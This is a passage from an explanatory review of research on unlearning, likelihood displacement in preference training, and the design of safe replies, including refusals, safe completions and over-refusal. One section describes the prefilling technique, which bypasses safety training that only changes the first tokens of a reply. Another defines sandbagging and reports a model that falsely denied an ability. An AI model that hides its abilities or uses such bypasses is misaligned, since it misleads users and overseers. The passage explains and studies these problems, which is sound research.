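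Their yes-or-no questions are harder to interpret. The model said yes to every true statement about the target people, but also to every false one. It had learned to say yes whenever a target's name appeared, so its correct answers here don't show whether it still knew the facts.

Sun and colleagues' alternative, DF-MCQ, doesn't train the model on any replacement sentence. A language model writes several hundred multiple-choice questions about the person, and training makes every option equally likely. For a question with *C* options, the loss is

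$$\mathrm{KL}\big[P_\theta\,\|\,\text{uniform}\big]=\ln C-H(P_\theta)$$

where *P* is the model's distribution over the options and *H* is its entropy. For the four answers about the invented author, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the entropy is 1.03 and the loss is 0.35. The loss reaches zero when each answer has a probability of 0.25. "True crime" is then still as likely as any other answer, but nobody can pick it out from the rest. A second term keeps the model's answers about other people unchanged.

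| Training | Open questions refused | True option chosen, people to forget | Right option chosen, related facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 74% | 77% |
| Averaging over other people | 9% | 37% | 73% |
| DF-MCQ | 93% | 19% | 63% |

The model refused even though the training contained no refusals. Sun and colleagues explain that a modern chat model already tends to decline when it has no information, so removing the information triggers that tendency. A second model, Qwen 2.5, refused 88 per cent of the time.

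Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Sun and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until the model refused to write about the target, which partly explains the high refusal rate. DF-MCQ also trains on multiple-choice questions, which gives it an advantage on a multiple-choice test. When they forced the model to answer yes or no, it said yes to 78 per cent of true statements and to between 58 and 66 per cent of false ones. That gap could come from a remnant of the fact, a clue in a person's name, or chance, since there were only 23 true statements. DF-MCQ also reduced accuracy on related facts by 14 percentage points.

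Sun and colleagues concede that there is no clear boundary between hiding a fact and removing it. They argue that if a model is trained on enough different false answers, the easiest thing for it to learn would be to drop the fact. AltPO's results partly support this. Training on five false answers worked much better than training on one, but ten worked no better than five.

Further fine-tuning can also reveal hidden knowledge. If a fact is still in the model's parameters, a small amount of fine-tuning can bring it back, even when that training was meant for something else. *Unlearners Can Lie* did not test for this, so its results don't show whether ReVa's refusals would persist after such fine-tuning.

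### Hiding the fact that anything was removed

Both kinds of replacement can reveal something to an attacker. *From Evasion to Concealment* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone asking a chatbot for a company's administrator password. A refusal for security reasons or a string of gibberish suggests that the model once had the password and may still have it, while a plausible wrong password does not.

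MEOW uses ChatGPT to write answers that contradict the true one. It selects a few according to how closely the model already reproduces them, then fine-tunes the model on those alone, with no retain set and no loss term that penalises the true answer. On TOFU's 10 per cent task with Llama 2, forget quality was 0.63, close to AltPO's 0.74, but model utility fell from 0.62 to 0.51.

This result seems to contradict Mekala and colleagues, who found that false answers alone achieved almost nothing. The results probably differ because Gu and colleagues trained harder. Their model lost about a sixth of its utility, while the one that Mekala and colleagues trained on false answers alone lost none. If this explanation is right, training on false answers can displace a true one without directly suppressing it, but it also damages other knowledge.

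Gu and colleagues also checked whether training on falsehoods makes a model less truthful in general. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 13 to 18 per cent, and scores on real authors and world facts rose too. These results are reassuring about other subjects, but they don't address the complaint in *Unlearners Can Lie*, which is about the false answers themselves.

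False answers can also leave traces. In the multiple-choice test by Sun and colleagues, the model trained by averaging gave the false option from its training a probability of 0.29, whereas an even split would give each option 0.20. Someone who asked enough questions might work out which falsehoods the developer had used, and so which facts the developer wanted to hide.

### Editing a fact into a refusal

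Model editing is another way to make a model say "I don't know". In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a refusal as the new answer and tested five editing methods on facts that Llama 2 had learned in its original training, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The scores below measure how many of the true answer's words appear in the model's answer, so a low score is better for facts the model should forget and a high score is better for facts it should keep.

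| Method | Forgotten facts | Forgotten facts, question reworded | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO towards "I don't know" | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| WISE (editing) | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit (editing) | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

Both editing methods made the model forget more than DPO did, while preserving far more. The damage found in AltPO's comparison therefore can't be explained by the choice of "I don't know" alone, since the method used to install it also matters. A low score doesn't prove that the model refused properly. For example, AlphaEdit's first answer to the question about *Pride and Prejudice* was "204 years ago".

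Before editing the model, Li and colleagues therefore had it write its own refusal for each question. Each refusal mentions the subject, for example by apologising for having no information on *Pride and Prejudice*. Twenty people rated the results from one to five. Tailored refusals raised AlphaEdit's ratings for trustworthiness by 0.13 and for relevance to the question by 0.23. For WISE, relevance rose by 0.39 but trustworthiness fell by 0.23. The changes are small, but they suggest that a refusal can be matched to the prompt, much as AltPO matches its false answers.

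A shared refusal has a practical advantage because several forgotten questions can be combined into one edit. Two older editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, broke the model when they had to make many separate edits. Li and colleagues joined five questions into one prompt with a single refusal, and with 80 facts to forget, both methods then performed almost as well as AlphaEdit. False answers can't be combined this way, because each question needs its own.

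### Which aim favours which replacement?

If the aim is coherence, the evidence rules out only suppressing the fact, but it doesn't show whether "I don't know" or another answer is the better replacement. A model trained with AltPO to give alternative answers responded sensibly more often than one trained on stock refusals when the forget set was large, but less often when it was small.

Whether a fact is really removed depends more on the training method than on the replacement answer. Models kept the true answer whether they were trained on false answers or on "I don't know". They forgot more thoroughly when training also targeted the old knowledge directly, by making the true answer less likely, making the answer options equally likely, or disrupting the activations. A developer can do that first and then choose what the model should say, as ReVa does.

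"I don't know" is a more honest replacement than another answer, provided the model no longer knows the fact. If a developer only wants the model to withhold the fact, "I can't share that" is more truthful.

Privacy is the hardest case to settle, because the least revealing answer is whatever the model says about people it has never heard of. TOFU's retrained models guess confidently, so an invented answer matches their behaviour and a refusal stands out. This gives AltPO and MEOW an advantage on the benchmark that they might not have elsewhere. Many chat assistants answer "I don't know" when asked about obscure people, so a confident invented biography from one of them would look suspicious. It could also harm the person who asked to be forgotten, by replacing true statements about them with false ones.

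## Can the preferred and rejected answers be too similar?

A model trained on a preference pair learns from the differences between the two answers. If the preferred answer is "She writes detective fiction" and the rejected one is "She writes true crime", they differ only in genre, so training should change only the genre. If the preferred answer were also longer and more cheerful, the model might learn to write long, cheerful answers. This is a reason to make the smallest edit that corrects the unwanted output, but preference training on very similar answers can make the preferred one less likely, and sometimes makes an answer with the opposite meaning more likely.

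### Minimal edits as training data

The idea has worked well for classifiers. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to reverse the verdict of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. In a review of a sports film, one worker changed the "worst" scene to the "wildest" and the rating from three stars to eight. The table shows how accurately a small neural network then classified new reviews as positive or negative.

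| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Edited | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

A network trained only on the original reviews had learned misleading cues, such as the film's genre. When the training data includes both versions of each review, each genre appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, so genre no longer predicts whether a review is positive.

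Later results were less encouraging. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that edited examples helped no more than the same number of ordinary ones. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. If every edit changes a verb, such as "eating" to "drinking", the model learns to check verbs and may ignore a change from "two children" to "three children". In their tests, a model trained on edits that insert words was 79 per cent accurate on new insertions but only 55 per cent accurate on edits that add or remove a negation, compared with 69 per cent for a model trained on ordinary examples. The edited data also strengthened some misleading cues, including negation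 words.

Larger edits may avoid part of this problem. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) generated looser rewrites of film reviews. Models trained on these rewrites did better on most reviews from unfamiliar sources than models trained on the crowd workers' edits.

These classifiers learned the correct label for both versions of a text. Preference training instead makes the model less likely to produce one version, which creates a further risk when the two are similar.

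### How preferring "No" can produce "Yes"

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the probability of preferred answers while the training loss improves. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

The simplest experiment used DPO to train models on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred and rejected answers were both single tokens. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

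| Model | Preferred and rejected answers | Probability of preferred answer | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
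| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "sure", also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The largest fall in probability came from a pair with opposite meanings, "Yes" and "No", but the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes". When the two answers had similar meanings, some of the lost probability went to answers that meant the opposite.

The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts. A second model ranked refusals above compliant answers, and a reward model ranked answers of the same type. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training mostly favoured one refusal over another. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate dropped from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma-2B-IT's dropped from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent.

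### The geometry behind it

A language model summarises the text so far as a vector, called a *hidden embedding*. It also stores a vector for each token, called an *unembedding*, and a token's score is the inner product of the two. To raise the preferred token's score relative to the rejected one's, training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred unembedding minus the rejected one. Razin and colleagues show that the log-probability of any other token *z* then changes at the rate

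$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\pi(z\mid x)=a\,\langle W_z,\;W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle+b$$

*W* is a token's unembedding vector, *y*⁺ and *y*⁻ are the preferred and rejected tokens, *a* is positive, and *b* is the same for every *z*. The tokens that gain most are those whose vectors point in the same direction as the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' vectors.

Suppose one number in each word's vector records how affirmative the word is, with 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". If "No" is the preferred answer and "Never" the rejected one, the negative meaning they share cancels out when "Never" is subtracted from "No", leaving 1. Training therefore moves the hidden embedding towards affirmation, and the score of "Yes" rises. If "Yes" is preferred to "No", the difference is 2, which also favours affirmation, but in that case the trainers wanted affirmation.

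Training also adjusts the preferred token's vector, which raises the token's score. The token's probability falls only if the effect on other tokens is stronger, which is more likely when the preferred and rejected vectors are closely aligned.

An answer of many tokens has a hidden embedding at each position. For these, Razin and colleagues derived the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

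$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^+,y^-)=\Big\langle\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|}h_{x,y^+_{<k}},\;\sum_{k'=1}^{|y^-|}h_{x,y^-_{<k'}}\Big\rangle-\Big\lVert\sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|}h_{x,y^+_{<k}}\Big\rVert^2$$

Each *h* is the hidden embedding just before a token of the answer, and these vectors are summed for each answer. The score is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. If the preferred sum is (3, 1), a rejected answer with a sum of (4, 2) scores 14 − 10 = 4, and one with a sum of (1, 3) scores 6 − 10 = −4. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability.

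Longer rejected answers tend to score higher because they add more vectors to the sum. A length-normalised version averages each answer's vectors instead of summing them.

The derivation covers only the immediate effect of training and assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, but its predictions held in real models. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a standard dataset by CHES score, then trained a model on each of five groups of 512 pairs taken from different points in the ranking. The higher a group's scores, the more the probability of its preferred answers fell. Neither edit distance nor the similarity of the final hidden embeddings predicted these drops.

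### Filtering pairs or adding a supervised loss

Razin and colleagues then compared two ways to prevent the drop in refusals. They either trained only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, or kept every pair and added the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer. Both worked, but filtering raised the refusal rate more.

Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more were kept, so a developer would have to discard most of the data. Low-scoring pairs tended to contain one refusal and one compliant answer, so selecting such pairs directly might achieve much of the same effect without computing scores.

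Pal and colleagues had proposed another remedy, DPO-Positive, earlier in 2024. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes it as a response to the loss of accuracy when DPO trains on pairs with a small edit distance. Such pairs are risky because any opening words the two answers share cancel out of the DPO loss. In the pair about the invented author, both answers begin with "She writes". Those words contribute the same amount to both log-probabilities, so nothing in the loss keeps them likely.

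DPO-Positive adds a penalty when the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was at the start. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, give the loss, which in the notation used earlier for DPO is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)-\lambda\max(0,-s(y_w))\,\big]\Big)\Big]$$

where *s* is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the first section's example, both answers became less likely and the DPO loss still improved. With λ at 5, the loss instead worsens from 0.69 to 0.79. Both answers can still fall while the loss improves, but only if the rejected answer's log-probability falls more than six times as far as the preferred one's.

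Preventing displacement doesn't necessarily produce a better chatbot. Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on general chat data with several remedies for displacement, then had GPT-4.1 compare each resulting model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Training | Win rate, adjusted for answer length |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.73% |
| DPO | 9.37% |
| DPO with a supervised loss | 4.25% |
| DPO-Positive | 4.53% |
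| DPO on half the pairs, chosen by CHES | 6.16% |
| DPO on 90% of the pairs, chosen by CHES | 8.13% |
| MixDPO | 14.42% |

Every remedy except MixDPO, the paper's own method, did worse than plain DPO. This fits Razin and colleagues' view that displacement is often harmless in general chat, where many answers are about equally good. But in safety training, the alternative to a refusal may be a harmful answer.

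MixDPO uses DPO on pairs whose answers received clearly different quality ratings. It then fine-tunes on the preferred answers from the remaining pairs, so those pairs are no longer used to make any answer less likely. MixDPO led on one benchmark, but on a second, Arena-Hard, it scored 16.6 per cent and DPO scored 20.4.

### Revised answers that made good pairs

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about similar pairs in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024). In their method, CLAIR, a stronger model improves an answer from the model being trained, changing as little as possible. The original becomes the rejected answer and the revision becomes the preferred one. In one example, the revision corrects the number of Paris restaurants in a table from two to three and keeps most of the rest.

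They compared CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs from the same 32,000 prompts. In two of them, a judge chose the better of two answers, which came from the model itself in one method and from other models in the other. In the third, the stronger model wrote the preferred answer from scratch. The table shows the best change at any point in training in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers.

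| Source of pairs | Word overlap between the answers | Change with DPO | Change with APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR revisions | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Judge, model's own answers | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Judge, other models' answers | 18% | +1.10 | +0.80 |
| Stronger model's new answers | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 |

The last row is the most useful comparison because its preferred answers came from the same stronger model as CLAIR's, so that model's ability alone can't explain CLAIR's gain. The gain probably comes from having fewer irrelevant differences between the preferred and rejected answers. But with DPO, CLAIR did worse than pairs of the trained model's own answers.

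APO-zero, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed, separates the two answers in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sigma\big(\beta s(y_w)\big)+\sigma\big(\beta s(y_l)\big)$$

APO-zero's first step is in the same direction as DPO's, but their updates soon differ. Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred answer's log-probability hasn't changed and the rejected one's has fallen by 50. DPO then gives both answers a weight of only 0.007, so it barely pushes up the preferred answer's probability. APO-zero also gives the rejected answer 0.007 but still gives the preferred one 0.25. On pairs held out from training, preferred answers were consistently more likely under APO-zero than under DPO, where their probability rose at first and then fell.

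The size of APO-zero's advantage is uncertain. On a later version of the same benchmark, CLAIR improved the score by 5.95 points with APO-zero and 5.05 with DPO.

### Different kinds of similarity

Some of the disagreement comes from using "similar" to mean different things. CLAIR's revisions were close to the originals only compared with other datasets, since the average pair still differed by more than 1,100 character edits. The revisions also differed from the originals in quality, whereas two refusals of the same request may not differ in any way that matters. Answers can also be similar in quality rating, but Pang and colleagues found that such answers tended to be further apart in meaning, as measured by an embedding model.

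Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, combine two of these ideas by dividing the difference in quality by the total difference between the answers:

$$\mathrm{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

Here *r_Δ* is the gap in a reward model's scores, *e* is the edit distance and *p* is the gap in log-probability under the starting model. A pair scores well if the preferred answer is clearly better and little else has changed.

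The researchers sampled several answers to each prompt from Llama 2, chose pairs in different ways and trained with DPO. Choosing pairs by DCRM gave a win rate of 22.4 per cent on a chat benchmark. Choosing the pairs with the smallest differences, regardless of quality, gave 14.8 per cent, not much above the model's 12.6 per cent before DPO. Small differences therefore seem to help only when they include the improvement that training is meant to teach.

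For the invented author, preferring "detective fiction" to "true crime" passes this test because the edit removes the unwanted fact. Displacement might also do little harm there, since the answer "fantasy" would remove that fact too. Preferring "She mainly writes true crime" to "She writes true crime" would be a smaller edit, but it would teach nothing useful because it keeps the unwanted fact. Redirecting an image concept to a synonym has a similar problem.

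### Newer models and other training methods

Later studies have also found displacement. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirmed that when both answers become less likely, probability moves to outputs outside the training data. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found a milder form in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's own answers to each prompt. Correct answers became less likely or only slightly more likely, which the paper calls *lazy* likelihood displacement.

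*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extended the theory to models that use search tools and identified two causes. One is that wrong answers have hidden embeddings similar to those of correct ones. The other is that the model already assigns the wrong answers low probability, which is when the squeezing effect is strongest.

The second cause helps explain advice that seems to contradict Razin and colleagues. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* recommends keeping "hard" rejected answers and reducing the weight of easy ones. Hard answers are those to which the model still assigns high probability, and they needn't resemble the preferred answer. A 72-billion-parameter model trained with this weighting and a gentler first stage of fine-tuning scored 74.6 per cent on MMMU, a test of questions about images, compared with 71.1 per cent after plain DPO.

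Other remedies change the loss more selectively. Ren proposes giving less weight to only those tokens in wrong answers that make correct answers less likely, because discarding wrong answers could reduce exploration. *ACPO* (2026), which also covers models that handle images, limits how far the rejected answer can dominate training. Its method produced about the same gap between the two answers as DPO, but left the preferred answer more likely.

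Researchers have not settled how much similarity itself contributes. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies identify similar pairs as a cause but measure similarity differently, and concludes only that such pairs "might contribute more than others". Most of the experiments also used older models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

Developers can check for displacement by tracking the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers on held-out pairs, as *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* does. A fall in the preferred answer's log-probability is a warning sign, but developers can only tell whether "No" has been replaced by "no" or by "Yes" if they sample the model's new answers.

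## What should replace a harmful answer?

The nearest alternative to a harmful answer is usually another harmful answer, such as the same instructions in different words. A good replacement has to differ enough from the original to be safe, but it can still address what the person asked. Suppose someone asks a model how thieves steal cars. They might want to protect their own car, write a novel or commit a theft. A developer could train the model to give any of four replies instead of full instructions.

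| Reply | Example | What the user can tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." | The model is withholding help, but not why, or what else it could offer |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | "I won't explain how to steal a car, since that could help a thief, but I can suggest ways to protect yours." | What the model is withholding, why, and what help is available |
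| General answer without the dangerous detail | An overview of common methods, with a note that it leaves out specifics | Part of what they asked for, and that there is more |
| Silently weakened answer | The same overview, presented as complete | Nothing about what is missing |

The silently weakened answer can mislead a harmless user. A car owner might mistake the overview for a full list and guard against only the methods it mentions. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog defines "sandbagging" as intentionally downplaying or denying one's abilities. Its author describes telling someone who wanted more raisins that there were none left, instead of refusing to hand them over. Claude 3 Sonnet, an old model, similarly claimed that it couldn't draw pictures out of text characters, although it could.

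### Why a refusal may be only a few words deep

A bare refusal is the easiest reply to train, because one sentence fits every harmful prompt. But the model may learn little more than how to begin a refusal. *ShallowDefend* (2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training changed models' predictions almost only in the first few tokens of an answer. If an attacker can write those tokens, a technique known as prefilling, the model continues much as it would have before safety training.

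Fine-tuning a model to refuse may mostly change the first word of its reply. Suppose trainers want the reply "Sorry, I can't help with that", and the starting model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.02 after a harmful prompt. The rest is easy to predict once "Sorry" is in place, so suppose each of the five later words has a probability of 0.95. The first word then has a loss of 3.91, and the other five have a combined loss of 0.26. About 94 per cent of the loss comes from the first word, which leaves little for training to correct in the rest.

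*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) makes a similar argument in general form. It shows that language models' tendency to continue a text the way it began shrinks the training signal at later positions. Part of the proof doesn't depend on the safety objective. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces the problem to a training signal that fades over the course of the answer, and proposes a method for extending the change to the end.

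A longer refusal doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because an explanation that follows "Sorry" is also fairly predictable. *ShallowDefend* keeps the change near the beginning of the response but makes it harder to bypass. The model first assesses the request and records a decision, which controls the answer that follows. The trained model differed from an unaligned one throughout the assessment, with the difference peaking near the decision and then fading.

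### Three kinds of reply in place of two

Refusal training also requires the model to either answer or refuse every request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the weakness of this approach with o3, which OpenAI trained this way. When asked for the same technical information about setting off fireworks in two wordings, o3 answered the neutral wording in full and refused the more suspicious one. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to give safe completions, declined to give specifics even for the neutral wording. It referred the user to safety standards and licensed professionals, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers.

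OpenAI began by changing its policy on illicit activity so that it depends on whether the reply would make harm materially easier, rather than whether the user is seeking instructions for wrongdoing. A broad overview of how car thieves work is therefore acceptable. But if the user states an intention to cause harm, the model should decline to give even information that the policy otherwise allows.

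Training then has two stages. In the first, the researchers add the relevant policy to each prompt and have a reasoning model write out its reasoning and an answer. Another model, which also has the policy, discards unsafe answers. The model in training learns to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the original prompts, without seeing the policy. The examples teach it to choose among three kinds of reply:

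- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- a safe completion, which gives general guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the subject but doesn't rule it out
- a refusal with a short reason and constructive alternatives, if even a partial answer would be unsafe.

None of the three is a bare refusal. A safe completion may also be harder to learn by changing only the first few words of an answer, because an overview of car theft can open with the same words as a dangerous answer. The model then has to learn the difference from later in the text. Yuan and colleagues didn't test this.

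### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

The second stage is reinforcement learning. One reward model scores the safety of each reply, *s*, from zero for a severe or definite violation to one for full compliance with the policy. Another scores its helpfulness, *h*, also from zero to one. A reply can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering relevant alternatives and a clear explanation for refusing. The reward is the product:

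$$r=h\cdot s$$

The table applies this to the question about car thieves, with made-up scores. In one case, the user's intention is unclear. In the other, the user has said they plan to steal a neighbour's car, so the policy forbids even the overview. For simplicity, helpfulness is the same in both cases.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety, intention unclear | Reward, intention unclear | Safety, intention stated | Reward, intention stated |
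|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview with too much detail | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| General overview | 0.60 | 1 | **0.60** | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 | **0.40** |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

The general overview is the best response when the user's intention is unclear, and the refusal with alternatives is best when the user has stated a harmful intention. For a harmless question, such as how a car alarm works, a full answer has a safety score of one and receives the maximum reward.

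Multiplying the two scores gives a severe violation zero, however helpful it is. Adding them would separate the worst replies less clearly. Full instructions would earn 1.00 and a bare refusal 1.05, so training would only slightly favour the refusal.

The product can still favour an answer with a small violation. If the safety model gave the overly detailed overview 0.8 instead of 0.5, its reward would be 0.64, higher than the safe one's. In this example, any safety score above 0.75 would have the same effect. The formula also has no separate term for honesty. A silently weakened answer is as safe as one that states what it leaves out, and it earns less only if the helpfulness model detects the omission.

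### Results on ChatGPT prompts

Yuan and colleagues tested two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In the controlled pair, both models resembled o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and differed only in their safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. About two thirds of the prompts were about illicit activity, and the rest were about hate, sexual content and sensitive information.

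Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model classified the user's intent from the prompt alone, judged whether each answer broke OpenAI's policy, and rated the safe answers for helpfulness from one to four. The table compares the models given safe-completion training with the refusal-trained ones. "Dual-use" requests are those that could serve a harmless or harmful purpose.

| User's intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 | Helpfulness, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
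|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 percentage points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | More than 1 point higher | 10 percentage points higher | Much higher |

The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is partly due to the rating scale. By definition, a bare refusal scores 1, a reply that offers safety advice scores 2, and a reply that offers useful alternatives scores 3. A model that replaces bare refusals with either kind of reply therefore gains at least a point, whether or not anyone benefits from what it offers.

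The production comparison can't isolate the effect of safe completions, because GPT-5 Thinking and o3 also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. The controlled comparison is better evidence and shows a smaller benefit. In that comparison, safety improved clearly only on dual-use prompts, where a choice between answering and refusing should work worst.

OpenAI's researchers ran the study and used a model to apply the company's own policy, so they also recruited outside reviewers who didn't see the policy. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

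| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers agreed with the automated grading on the main points and preferred the safe-completion models when weighing helpfulness and safety together.

### Do partial answers leak useful detail?

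A model that gives a general overview instead of a bare refusal can include a detail it should have left out. There was some sign of this in the controlled experiment, where the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one on malicious prompts about illicit activity.

Yuan and colleagues reply that the remaining failures are milder. They had a reasoning model rate the harmfulness of every unsafe answer as negligible, low, moderate or high, this time without the policy. In both pairs, and for every type of intent, safe-completion training shifted unsafe answers from the upper two levels towards the lower two. The share of answers that the human reviewers considered clearly unsafe was also lower, by a third in the controlled pair and by half for GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3.

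OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account of the work, suggests this is because a model that has learned to limit its answers is more cautious about detail even when it complies. A refusal-trained model that misjudges a request answers it in full, as o3 did with the fireworks request.

Biology is the hardest test because many dangerous questions look like ordinary research questions. On 620 prompts about biological risk, the controlled models were equally safe, and the one with safe-completion training scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, 14.7 per cent were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers, so serious failures were rarer overall.

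These results answer the objection only for single replies, because the graders assessed one answer at a time. The study doesn't show how much someone could learn by collecting acceptable fragments from many conversations. A bare refusal has an advantage against someone doing this, but it also turns away everyone else who asks.

### Refusals for people in distress

Some harmful requests come from people who are themselves in danger, and a curt refusal may leave them worse off. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) designed refusals for requests involving suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, substance use, weapons, and violence. Each response consists of a supportive refusal, a brief calming or self-help step, a referral to outside help, and a short encouraging close. The researchers drew the content from established methods such as psychological first aid and motivational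 interviewing.

They wrote 14 example replies, had a psychology expert review them, and matched them to 8,019 prompts from existing safety datasets. They then tried two ways of getting Qwen 3.5 27B, an open model, to reply in this style: a long system prompt that described the approach and told the model to adapt it to the user, and fine-tuning on about 7,000 of the prompts and their replies, with added reasoning. A larger Qwen model judged the results on 500 new prompts.

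| Version | Refused | Referred to outside help | Psychological grounding (1 to 5) | Relevance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.6% | 64.8% | 3.38 | 3.90 |
| With the PsychoSafe prompt | 96.0% | 95.2% | 4.56 | 4.52 |
| Fine-tuned | 100.0% | 99.8% | 3.86 | 3.37 |

The prompt includes instructions to provide grounding and referrals, so higher scores on those mainly show that the model followed it. The fall in relevance after fine-tuning is more informative. The fine-tuned model treated some factual questions as crises and sometimes mistook a victim or witness for a person planning violence. Each of the 14 replies had been used for more than 500 prompts on average, so the model had learned a script. A fixed refusal can evidently be a poor replacement even when it is long and kind.

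The fine-tuned model also behaved inconsistently on other tests. On SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of risk, it complied with none of the harmful requests, while the original model complied with 17 per cent. On unsafe prompts from XSTest, it refused only 17 per cent, while the original refused 59 per cent. Barmina and colleagues think it treated the XSTest prompts as outside its five subjects. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the SORRY-Bench result, because SORRY-Bench also goes well beyond those subjects. The two benchmarks used different small models as judges, and one of them may have misclassified the supportive replies.

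Barmina and colleagues did not test the replies on people in distress. They say that judging whether such refusals help would take a separate study with safeguards for participants.

### Rewarding harmful thoughts and safe answers

Training can also change how a model decides whether to refuse. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that models refuse harmless requests partly because their reasoning merely endorses a decision they have already made. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, to explore the harmful reading of a request before giving a safe answer. On harmful prompts, the reward for each token depends on where it appears:

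$$r_k=\begin{cases}\min\big(H(z),\,0.3\big) & \text{if token } k \text{ is in the reasoning } z\\[2pt] 1-H(y) & \text{if token } k \text{ is in the answer } y\end{cases}$$

*H* is the highest harmfulness score a moderation model gives the text in any category. If the reasoning scores 0.5 and the answer scores 0.1, the cap limits the reward for the reasoning tokens to 0.3, while the answer tokens receive a reward of 0.9. On harmless prompts, the reward measures helpfulness instead.

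Kim and Kumar first tried giving every token the sum of the two rewards. The answers soon became safe, but the reasoning grew steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, where the answers also became less helpful. Keeping the two rewards separate prevented both problems.
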